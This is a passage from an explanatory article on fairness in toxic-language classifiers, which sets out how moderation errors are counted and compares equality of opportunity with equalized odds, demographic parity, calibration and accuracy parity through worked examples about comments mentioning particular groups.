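# Fairness of toxic-language classifiers and the equality-of-opportunity criterion in text moderation

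## How toxicity classifiers moderate text and how their errors are counted

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores a piece of text, usually an online comment, for how likely people are to find it rude or abusive. News sites, forums and social media companies use these programs because their users post far more than human moderators can read. The classifiers flag some harmless comments and pass some abusive ones, and they make more of these mistakes on comments by or about some groups of people than on others. One criterion for a fair classifier is equality of opportunity, which the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016 for decisions such as lending. It requires that people who deserve the good outcome get it equally often, whatever their group. How the criterion applies to comments depends a good deal on what happens to them after scoring.

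### What counts as toxic

Much of the research uses a definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds tools against online abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. The definition does not mention race, religion or any other group.

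*AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, defines hate speech as public speech that expresses hate or encourages violence towards people because of something like their race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Calling a stranger an idiot is toxic but isn't hate speech. A politely worded argument for driving out a religious minority is hate speech, but a rater who goes by tone might not call it rude.

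Papers disagree on where "abusive language" belongs in this scheme. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) uses it as the umbrella term for any language that harms, insults, demeans or intimidates people. *AfriHate* treats it as a separate category from hate speech that covers swearing and name-calling. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) classes it as a type of toxicity, alongside hate speech and sexual harassment. Researchers commonly call the whole field abusive language detection, which is consistent with using "abusive language" as the umbrella term.

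The loose vocabulary has affected research. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found studies that used toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech or political incivility without saying that the two differ from toxicity. It also found that Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while its instructions to raters required only one of these. The second requirement is doubtful, since the paper cites evidence that people spend less time on social media when toxic posts disappear from their feeds.

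### From a comment to a decision

Suppose someone posts the harmless comment "I am a gay man" under a news article. Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave this comment an unreasonably high toxicity score.

People label comments first. For one large Jigsaw dataset, crowd workers marked each comment as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, describe. Most comments went to between three and ten raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. If seven out of ten call a comment toxic, the classifier's target for that comment is 70%. (Raters disagree a lot, and some of the disagreement follows who they are.)

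During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output for each comment comes close to the raters' label. Dixon and colleagues used 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The program learns which wording tends to go with each label, without being given a definition of toxicity. The word "gay" appeared disproportionately in these toxic comments, so the word itself came to raise the score.

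The trained classifier gives every new comment a score between 0 and 1, which should be read as a probability only with caution. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw scaled its scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. Real comment sections contain a far smaller share. If 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in the evenly split set are toxic, the odds that such a comment is toxic are 4 to 1. On a site where only 8% of comments are toxic, and where toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same as before, those odds are multiplied by 8/92. They fall to roughly 0.35 to 1, so only about 26% of the comments scoring 0.8 are toxic.

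A site usually acts on scores by picking a threshold and flagging any comment that scores above it. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for comment software that news sites can install, describes one set-up, with a default threshold of 0.8. An author whose comment scores higher gets a warning and a chance to reword it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the software keeps it off the page until a human moderator accepts or rejects it. For example, if "I am a gay man" scores 0.85, the software warns its author that the comment may be toxic and, if rewording doesn't lower the score enough, holds it for a moderator.

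Other sites use the score differently. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, mention tools that sort comments by score for moderators and tools that publish low-scoring comments without human review. Platforms also use classifiers to show a post to fewer people without deleting it, which Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, calls reduction. A platform can also delete whatever scores above the threshold. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Jigsaw's classifier, advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Large platforms adopted their own automated systems anyway. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, trace how automated flagging and removal went from an occasional tool to the normal way platforms enforce their rules, and they identify the 2020 pandemic as the turning point.

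### Perspective API and what is replacing it

Most of the research examines or relies on Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw has run since 2017. A program sends it a text and gets back a toxicity score and scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. In 83 of them it was mainly a system to test or compare against. Another 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, 29 to filter the training text of language models, and 61 to grade what language models write.

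Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company says that AI has moved on and fewer people want a standalone tool for this, and it offers no direct help with switching to another. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without a public record of versions, so an error rate in an older study applies only to the version running when it was measured. When one group of researchers rescored a standard set of text prompts with a later version, around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. After the closure, nobody will be able to run any version again to check the older results. Hartmann and colleagues have saved one snapshot of Perspective's scores, covering 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

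Perspective's successors fall roughly into those that keep Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and those that let the user define it. Detoxify, a free downloadable classifier, keeps Jigsaw's definition because it was trained on data Jigsaw released for public competitions. With a prompted language model, the site writes its own rules and gives them to the model along with the comment, and the model judges whether the comment breaks them. Guardrail models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models trained specifically for this task. On the support pages of Discourse, which makes forum software, a reply to users asking about the old Perspective plugin directed them to a prompted model, partly because each community can adapt the model to its own character.

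Ordinary classifiers will stay in use for now. According to Kath, Badhe and colleagues' *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), checking every post with a large language model is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so a smaller model typically handles most posts and the large one gets the doubtful cases. Still, the share of work going to AI is growing fast. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI was already doing half of its content review in June 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The company wants language models to do more than 90% of the work for some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

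Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* in November about posts being wrongly taken down, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers in its latest tests. These statements can both be true, because Meta's figure is an average, which can improve even while the mistakes on one group's posts get worse.

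### Counting the errors

To find out whether that is happening, one has to count mistakes separately for each group, and there are several ways to count. The usual starting point is a confusion table, which sets the classifier's decisions against the human labels. Here is an invented one for 1,000 comments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Labelled non-toxic | 45 | 855 | 900 |
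| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

In this field, "positive" means toxic, so a false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a toxic comment that it misses.

The base rate is the share of comments that raters labelled toxic, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic comments that it misses, 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, 80 of 125, or 64%.

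The last two are easy to confuse. An FPR of 5% means that a harmless comment has a 5% chance of being flagged. But 36% of the comments a moderator sees in the flagged pile are harmless, because harmless comments far outnumber toxic ones overall. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because this classifier gets 93.5% of its decisions right and a program that never flagged anything would get 90%.

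Precision depends on the base rate, even when the TPR and FPR stay the same. In Borkan and colleagues' data, raters labelled 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mention homosexuality. A classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% would have a precision of 58% at a base rate of 8%, and 86% at a base rate of 28%.

All these figures also depend on the threshold. A site that raises it will flag fewer harmless comments and miss more toxic ones. To evaluate the scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. For example, two toxic comments scoring 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones scoring 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 form six pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment. The toxic comment scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the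 AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

A good AUC within each group can hide a large difference between groups. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that scores comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". Within each set, it separates toxic from harmless comments with an AUC of 0.93. But comments containing "short" get much higher scores overall, so many harmless ones score higher than toxic comments from the other two sets. The AUC for all three sets combined is only 0.79. If the same threshold is used for every comment, more harmless comments containing "short" will be flagged than harmless comments from the other sets.

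### The same score can do different harm

Whether such a shift harms anyone depends on how the site uses the score, so Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias from unfairness. A toxicity classifier is biased by design, since it is meant to score toxic comments higher. The bias is unintended when the score also depends on something it shouldn't, for instance when comments containing the word "gay" score high whether or not they are toxic. Unfairness is the harm that can follow when someone puts the model to use.

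They consider three uses of a model with this flaw. If a website removes every comment above the threshold, people will find it harder to post comments that use the word "gay", which is unfair to them. If moderators instead read every comment before it appears, starting with the highest scores, they will read comments with "gay" first and may publish them earlier, while people who did not use the word wait longer. If the moderators publish a whole batch at once, the order in which they read it may make no difference to any author.

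The second case depends on every comment having to wait for review. If the site instead published low-scoring comments immediately and held only the rest, the same high score would again delay the author's comment. Reduction leaves the comment up but shows it to fewer people, and an author who does not know about this can hardly appeal.

When a classifier scores an abusive comment too low, the error affects the people the comment attacks rather than its author. Where moderators review published comments from the highest score down, these comments stay up longest. If the classifier is particularly bad at recognising abuse of one group, that group is exposed to it for longer.

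Which error count to use also depends on how a site uses the scores. A false positive rate (FPR) can be computed only after someone sets a threshold, and Borkan and colleagues warn that the choice of threshold can change the results drastically. An FPR measured at 0.8 describes a site that warns, holds or removes at 0.8. For a site that only sorts comments, it is more useful to know how often harmless comments about one group score higher than toxic comments that do not mention that group. Borkan and colleagues measure this with an AUC computed on just those two sets.

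## Equality of opportunity and the fairness criteria it competes with

Counting errors separately for each group does not determine which differences between groups are unfair. A classifier might flag harmless comments at the same rate in two groups, while a flagged comment from one group is far more likely to be toxic than one from the other. Whether that is fair depends on the criterion. Researchers have proposed several, mostly in work on lending, bail and hiring, and they are easiest to explain with loans.

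### Demographic parity

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, without discriminating by race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that simply leaving race out of the data is ineffective, because other facts about an applicant often reveal it.

Another common proposal is demographic parity, under which the bank approves the same share of applicants in every group. Write A for the applicant's group (0 or 1), Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal). Reading the vertical bar as "given that", demographic parity is

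Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Statistical parity does not depend on the true outcome, so anyone can check it without knowing, for example, which loan applicants would have repaid. This makes it popular in practice. According to Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends an equivalent check for organisations that use profiling to pick people for closer investigation.

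Hardt and colleagues have two objections to demographic parity, both of which they trace to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. One is that it does not ensure fairness. A bank could choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without ill will if the bank has too little data on the second group to tell its good applicants from its bad ones.

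The other objection is that demographic parity can rule out correct decisions. Suppose 80% of one group would repay a loan and 60% of the other would. A bank that knew exactly who would repay and lent only to them would violate demographic parity. To comply, it would have to turn away people who would repay or lend to people who wouldn't.

### Equalized odds and equality of opportunity

Hardt and colleagues instead compare people who have the same true outcome. Their stricter criterion, equalized odds, is

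Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Equalized odds requires both groups to have equal true positive rates (TPRs) and equal false positive rates (FPRs). In a lending example where the positive class (y = 1) is people who would repay, equal TPRs mean that people who would repay get loans at the same rate in both groups. Equal FPRs mean that people who would default (y = 0) also get loans at the same rate in both groups.

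Equality of opportunity keeps only the part about people who deserve the good outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The bank may then approve would-be defaulters at different rates in different groups.

A perfect predictor meets both criteria. If Ŷ equals Y for everyone, the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 0% in each group, regardless of how many people in the group would repay. Improving a predictor also leaves less room for a gap between groups. If the TPR is above 98% in every group, their TPRs can differ by less than two percentage points.

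Useless predictors can also satisfy the criterion. A bank that refuses everyone has a TPR and an FPR of zero in both groups, and if it decides by coin toss, both rates are 50% in both groups. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat the criterion as a constraint and look for the most profitable or most accurate decisions that satisfy it.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" calls demographic parity, equalized odds and equality of opportunity "oblivious" criteria, because a test for any of them uses only the true outcome, the group and the prediction. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the test needs only eight counts, four from each group's confusion table. An outsider can therefore test a company's secret model, but only with trustworthy outcomes. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but the only labels for a comment's toxicity are raters' opinions.

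Equalized odds also applies to scores. A score meets it if people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group, and any single threshold on that score then meets it too. Borkan and colleagues turned this into a measure for toxicity scores. If toxic comments that mention a group had the same distribution of scores as other toxic comments, then half the time a random comment from the first set would outscore a random one from the second. Their "average equality gap" is the distance between the actual rate and one half, and they compute a separate gap for non-toxic comments. A gap of zero for toxic comments guarantees equal TPRs for at least one threshold, but not necessarily for the one a site uses.

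### Adjusting a score to meet the criteria

A score that fails can be a starting point for decisions that pass. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model alone and change only the step from score to decision. For each group, they compute the FPR and the TPR at every possible threshold and plot the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical one. The resulting line is the group's ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic). Here are some invented points from two such curves:

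| Group | Threshold | Repayers approved (TPR) | Defaulters approved (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 60% | 4% |
| 1 | 650 | 85% | 16% |
| 1 | 600 | 96% | 40% |
| 2 | 620 | 72% | 16% |

To satisfy equality of opportunity, the bank picks a true positive rate (TPR), draws a horizontal line at that height, and sets each group's threshold where the line crosses that group's curve. If it picks 72%, the threshold is 620 for group 2 and between 650 and 700 for group 1. At these thresholds, perhaps 9% of group 1's defaulters get loans, compared with 16% of group 2's. Equality of opportunity allows this difference.

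Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot, and the curves may not cross at a useful point. No single threshold gives group 1 a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 16%, because the threshold with an FPR of 16% has a TPR of 85%. The bank can reach that point by randomizing, approving everyone in group 1 who scores above 700, nobody who scores below 600, and a random third of those in between. Approving only those above 700 gives a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 4%. Approving everyone in between would add 36 percentage points to each rate, so approving a third of them adds 12, which brings the TPR to 72% and the FPR to 16%.

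This makes decisions about group 1 worse and does nothing for group 2. With a threshold of 650, the bank could have approved 85% of group 1's repayers at the same FPR. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that under equalized odds a classifier "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". They see an advantage in this, because the bank can then recover its profits only by improving its predictions for the group it predicts worst. That helps if the bank can buy better data. Until it does, some of the harm falls on repayers in group 1 whom the lottery turns down.

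Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers avoid default. With a single threshold for everyone, the lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among applicants who would have repaid, black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white applicants. The lender earned 92.8% of the maximum under equality of opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equality of opportunity therefore cost it less than a quarter as much profit as demographic parity.

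### Different causes behind the same statistics

Oblivious tests have a limitation that no amount of data removes. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate it with two imaginary worlds.

In the first scenario, group membership helps predict whether an applicant will repay. The bank also has a second predictor, such as the applicant's financial activity, which is related to group only through repayment. The best possible score adds the two together, so an applicant gains or loses points just for belonging to a group, which most people would call profiling.

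In the other world, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The best possible score is the applicant's wealth. This score does not use group membership, although members of the poorer group score lower on average.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Each group is half the population, and about 88% of one group repays, compared with 12% of the other. Group and outcome are each coded as +1 or −1. In the profiling world, the financial clue is the outcome plus random noise, and the best score is the sum of that clue and the group. In the wealth world, wealth has the same distribution within each group as this sum, and the chance of repayment rises with wealth exactly as it rises with the sum. Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result in both worlds.

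The best score violates equalized odds in both worlds, and the correction in both is to subtract the group from the score. This removes the profiling in the profiling world, but in the wealth world it adds a group adjustment to a score that had none, which Hardt and colleagues describe as "a form of 'corrective discrimination'".

The same ambiguity can arise with comments. Suppose a classifier often flags harmless comments that mention gay people. The word "gay" itself may raise the score, or the comments may come from heated political threads and the classifier may score heated wording too high on any topic. The error rates could be identical in both cases, so a researcher needs another test to identify the cause, such as changing the word and scoring the comment again. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise against treating a pass as proof of fairness or a failure as proof of unfairness.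 They propose using the criterion to find problems that deserve investigation.

### Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

Equalized odds requires both error rates to be equal across groups, so the requirement is the same whether "positive" means the good outcome or the bad one. For comments, "positive" again means toxic.

The base rates in Borkan and colleagues' data, 28.38% for comments mentioning homosexuality and 8.00% for all comments, are far enough apart to show the conflict. A classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% on both sets meets equalized odds exactly. For 10,000 comments of each kind, its results would be:

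| | Comments mentioning homosexuality | All comments |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 2,838 | 800 |
| Labelled non-toxic | 7,162 | 9,200 |
| Toxic and flagged (80%) | 2,270 | 640 |
| Non-toxic and flagged (5%) | 358 | 460 |
| Share flagged | 2,628 / 10,000 = 26% | 1,100 / 10,000 = 11% |
| Precision | 2,270 / 2,628 = 86% | 640 / 1,100 = 58% |
| Accuracy | (2,270 + 6,804) / 10,000 = 91% | (640 + 8,740) / 10,000 = 94% |

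"All comments" includes the ones that mention homosexuality, but the 10,997 comments identified as mentioning it are only 0.6% of the total, and leaving them out lowers the base rate only from 8.00% to about 7.9%.

The classifier has equal error rates and fails every other comparison in the table. Its makers could not fix this with better engineering short of perfection, because the differences follow from the base rates. If p is the base rate, the share of comments flagged is

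p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

When two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the shares of their comments that are flagged differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). Here that is 20.38 points × 0.75, or about 15 points. Bargh and colleagues use this to prove that demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case, a toxic comment is no more likely to be flagged than a harmless one.

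Imposing demographic parity in the example would cause many errors. If the classifier may flag only 11% of the comments mentioning homosexuality, it can catch at most 39% of the toxic ones, since 28% of these comments are toxic. If it has to flag 26% of all comments, it will flag at least a fifth of the harmless ones. Bargh and colleagues show the same effect with invented mortgage applicants, of whom 33% in the first group and 10% in the second would repay. When the bank approves 30% of each group and keeps the TPR at 70% in both, the FPR is 10% in the first group and about 26% in the second.

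Equal precision conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from an equation that holds in any confusion table:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that two groups with different base rates can have equal TPRs and equal precision, but only if their FPRs differ. Suppose the classifier had a precision of 58% and a TPR of 80% both on all comments and on comments mentioning homosexuality. The equation then gives an FPR of 5% on all comments, as before, and 23% on comments mentioning homosexuality. Harmless comments on that subject would be 4.6 times as likely to be flagged as harmless comments overall.

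Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that its high-risk ratings had the same precision for both groups. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision could not also have had equal error rates.

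### Calibration

Defenders of COMPAS also pointed out that it was calibrated: defendants with the same score had about the same chance of reoffending, whatever their race. For a toxicity classifier, calibration means a score of 0.8 corresponds to the same probability of toxicity whichever group a comment mentions. Without it, a moderator would have reason to treat two comments with the same score differently depending on the group. Calibration does not guarantee equal precision because, as Chouldechova notes, two groups can have different mixes of scores above the threshold. The group with a larger share of very high scores will then have higher precision.

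Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration conflicts with a version of equalized odds for scores. They use a strict form of calibration, in which 30% of the cases scored 0.3 are positive. They also require positive cases to have the same average score in both groups, and the same for negative cases. A score can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

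The core of the proof is short. Take 100 comments that all score 0.3. If the score is calibrated, 30 of them are toxic, and their scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so the average score in a group must equal its base rate p. Now let x be the average score of the group's harmless comments and y the average score of its toxic ones. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

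Let x be the average score of harmless comments and y the average score of toxic ones. If the scores are calibrated, x = 0.396 × (1 − y) for comments mentioning homosexuality and x = 0.087 × (1 − y) for all comments. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if prediction is perfect, with y = 1 and x = 0. If toxic comments average 0.7 in both sets, harmless comments must average about 0.12 when they mention homosexuality and 0.03 overall. So a calibrated score will normally be higher for harmless comments about a frequently attacked group, even without any mistake in training.

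Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) reports that, with a small margin of error, many models have roughly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision across groups at once, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets as evidence that the impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-offs.

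Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as close. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 80% and a precision of 86% on both sets of comments. By Chouldechova's equation, its FPR is 5% on comments mentioning homosexuality and 1.1% on all comments. The difference of four percentage points would pass if the margin were five points, even though harmless comments mentioning homosexuality get flagged 4.6 times as often. Kleinberg and colleagues measure closeness by ratio, which puts the two rates far apart. Since FPRs are usually low, a margin in percentage points can hide a large relative difference in how often harmless comments get flagged.

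### Accuracy parity

Some researchers would rather equalize accuracy. Accuracy parity, which *Maximal Fairness* (2023) lists as "overall accuracy equality", requires the classifier to be right equally often in each group:

Pr(Ŷ = Y | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = Y | A = 1)

In *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) defend a fairness criterion based on accuracy for target detection, a task that comes before toxicity detection. Their program identifies which groups a post is "directed at or about", whether or not the post is toxic. A toxicity classifier could use this information, since the same words can be harmless about one group and hateful about another. Gupta and colleagues argue that mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is exactly as bad as the reverse, so all mistakes should count the same, as they do when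 measuring accuracy.

They also offer a proof that accuracy parity and equalized odds are incompatible unless base rates are equal or the classifier guesses at random. A group's accuracy is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

If a classifier has the same TPR and FPR for two groups, its accuracy is the same for both when their base rates are equal. It is also the same when TPR + FPR = 1, because 1 − FPR then equals the TPR, so accuracy equals the TPR at any base rate.

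Gupta and colleagues mistakenly call this second case random prediction. Random guessing means that the TPR equals the FPR. The condition TPR + FPR = 1 instead describes a classifier that does equally well on positive and negative cases. A classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% satisfies it and is right 80% of the time in every group. A perfect classifier satisfies it too. They overlook this case in their second theorem, which is about equalized odds under another name.

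Under equalized odds, the gap in accuracy equals the gap in base rates times the difference between the TPR and the true negative rate (1 − FPR). In the toxicity example this is 20.38 points × (0.80 − 0.95), or about −3 points, which is the difference between 91% and 94% in the table. Equalized odds and accuracy parity therefore conflict for most classifiers, but not for one whose TPR equals its true negative rate. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), the paper that Gupta and colleagues cite for accuracy parity, presents a training method meant to achieve both criteria together. Making the two rates equal is not very attractive for moderation, though, because a site whose classifier catches 80% of toxic comments would have to flag 20% of harmless ones.

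Gupta and colleagues' illustration has the same problem as their proof. Of 200 posts, 100 target group A and 20 target group B. Under equalized odds, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%, accuracy is 75% for A and 71% for B. Under accuracy parity, it is 77% for both. But the TPRs under accuracy parity are 77% and 75%, and the FPRs are both 23%, so equalized odds very nearly holds too. Group B has fewer false alarms because the classifier raises fewer overall, and a classifier that met equalized odds exactly could do the same.

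Their practical worry is reasonable. With equal error rates, most of the posts that the program assigns to a rarely targeted group do not belong there, and a toxicity model trained on them would learn little about that group. In the illustration, 54 of the 70 posts assigned to group B under equalized odds are mistakes. Accuracy parity barely improves this low precision, since 41 of 56 are still mistakes.

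Accuracy parity, unlike equalized odds, can also hold when a classifier completely fails to detect posts about a small group. One dataset that Gupta and colleagues use has 44,816 posts that target at least one group, and about 2,000 of these target Native Americans. A program that never recognised such a post would still be right about 95% of the time for that group. If it were also right 95% of the time for Black people, whom roughly half of the posts target, accuracy parity would hold. Equalized odds would not, because the TPR would be zero for Native Americans and high for Black people.

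In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues avoid this by using balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true negative rate. Their training method cut the gap in balanced accuracy between the best and worst of seven groups from 21.9 points to 5.5, and raised balanced accuracy for Native Americans from 65% to 79%. The improvement is substantial, but it is not evidence for accuracy parity over equalized odds, because groups with the same TPR and FPR also have the same balanced accuracy, whatever their base rates.

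Gupta and colleagues do not extend the argument from equal costs to toxicity detection. They accept that catching abuse benefits the people it targets, so a gap in false negatives may be unjust. A false positive harms someone else, the person who wrote a harmless comment. Accuracy combines both kinds of mistake, so it can be equal across groups even when both error rates differ. In the toxicity example, if the TPR stayed at 80%, raising accuracy on comments mentioning homosexuality to the overall 94% would require flagging only 0.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 5% of harmless comments in general.

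## What equality of opportunity means when the decision is to remove a comment

Equality of opportunity protects people who deserve the good outcome. In lending, the good outcome is the positive decision, a loan, but a toxicity classifier's positive decision is a flag, which on some sites means the comment is removed. Anyone who applies the criterion to comments therefore has to decide what the good outcome is and who receives it. Researchers have given two different answers and called both equality of opportunity.

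### The author's reading and the target's reading

On the author's reading, the good outcome is that a harmless comment stays up, so harmless comments must stay up equally often in every group. This means equal false positive rates (FPRs), and it protects people who want to take part in a discussion. On the target's reading, which protects the people the abuse is about, the good outcome is that the site catches abuse. The classifier must then catch the same share of toxic comments in every group, which means equal true positive rates (TPRs).

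The original paper can support either reading. Hardt and colleagues' formula compares how often each group gets Ŷ = 1 among cases with Y = 1. They describe Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, with "not defaulting on a loan" as an example, but slightly earlier they give "default on loan" as an example of Y. Which outcome to call 1 is a convention. Toxicity datasets use 1 for toxic, so a researcher who copies the formula unchanged will compare TPRs, while one who first works out which outcome benefits the commenter will compare FPRs.

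Several papers from Google share the author's reading of equality of opportunity as equal false positive rates (FPRs). Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, studied a classifier in an unnamed product that acts against content breaking the product's rules. They rewrote the equality-of-opportunity formula to apply to content that breaks no rule, because a mistaken action hurts the user behind it. The FPR was 5.3 times as high for one group of users as for everyone else, and 2.18 times as high for another. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, use the same definition, but note in a footnote that equality of opportunity could also be framed as equal false negative rates (FNRs). *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024)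 applies the equal-FPR definition to a language model prompted to judge toxicity. The model's FPR was 89% higher on comments about Muslims than on comments about Christians, and 48% higher on comments about Jews.

Those figures would be irrelevant to equality of opportunity as Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023) use the term in *Same Same, But Different*. They prioritize harm to the targets of abuse, so they compare recall (the TPR) on toxic posts about men and about women. *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (2021), a case study on hate speech, also defines equal opportunity as a difference in TPRs. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) copy the original formula but apply it only to a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. For toxicity they use equalized odds, because they want a classifier to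 detect abuse in comments about every group without silencing any group.

The two readings can give different answers about which group is worse off. One model in *Same Same, But Different* caught about 13% of the toxic posts about men and 5% of those about women. It also flagged 1.2% of the harmless posts about men and 0.3% of those about women. Women are worse off by the target's reading, because the model misses more of the abuse about them. People who post about men are worse off by the author's reading, because the model flags their harmless posts four times as often.

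### An example with 2,000 comments

Suppose that a site's classifier produces these invented results on 1,000 comments that mention some group and 1,000 that do not:

| | Mention the group | Do not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 280 | 80 |
| Labelled harmless | 720 | 920 |
| Toxic and flagged | 252 | 72 |
| Harmless and flagged | 144 | 46 |
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 64% | 61% |
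| Share flagged | 40% | 12% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 95% |

The classifier satisfies the target's reading exactly and comes close to equal precision. It fails the author's reading because it is four times as likely to flag a harmless comment if the comment mentions the group. It therefore fails equalized odds, and it also fails demographic parity and accuracy parity. The table has no scores, so calibration can't be checked.

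The company that runs the site could truthfully say that its classifier meets equality of opportunity. Its moderators would probably notice nothing wrong, since the flagged comments they read are about equally likely to be toxic whether or not they mention the group. The classifier harms people who write harmless comments. With an FPR of 5%, it would have flagged 36 harmless comments that mention the group. It flagged 144, so the gap accounts for 108. The people the comments are about also have reason to complain, despite the equal TPRs. The classifier misses 28 toxic comments that mention the group and only 8 that don't, because more of the toxic comments mention the group.

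The obvious repair is a higher threshold for comments that mention the group. Its cost depends on how the scores are spread, which the table doesn't show, but signal detection theory offers a rough estimate. This is a model from psychology that Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, use to study human labellers at Facebook. It assumes that the scores of harmless and toxic comments form two bell curves of equal width. The position of the threshold t and the distance d′ between the curves then follow from the error rates:

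t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) and d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

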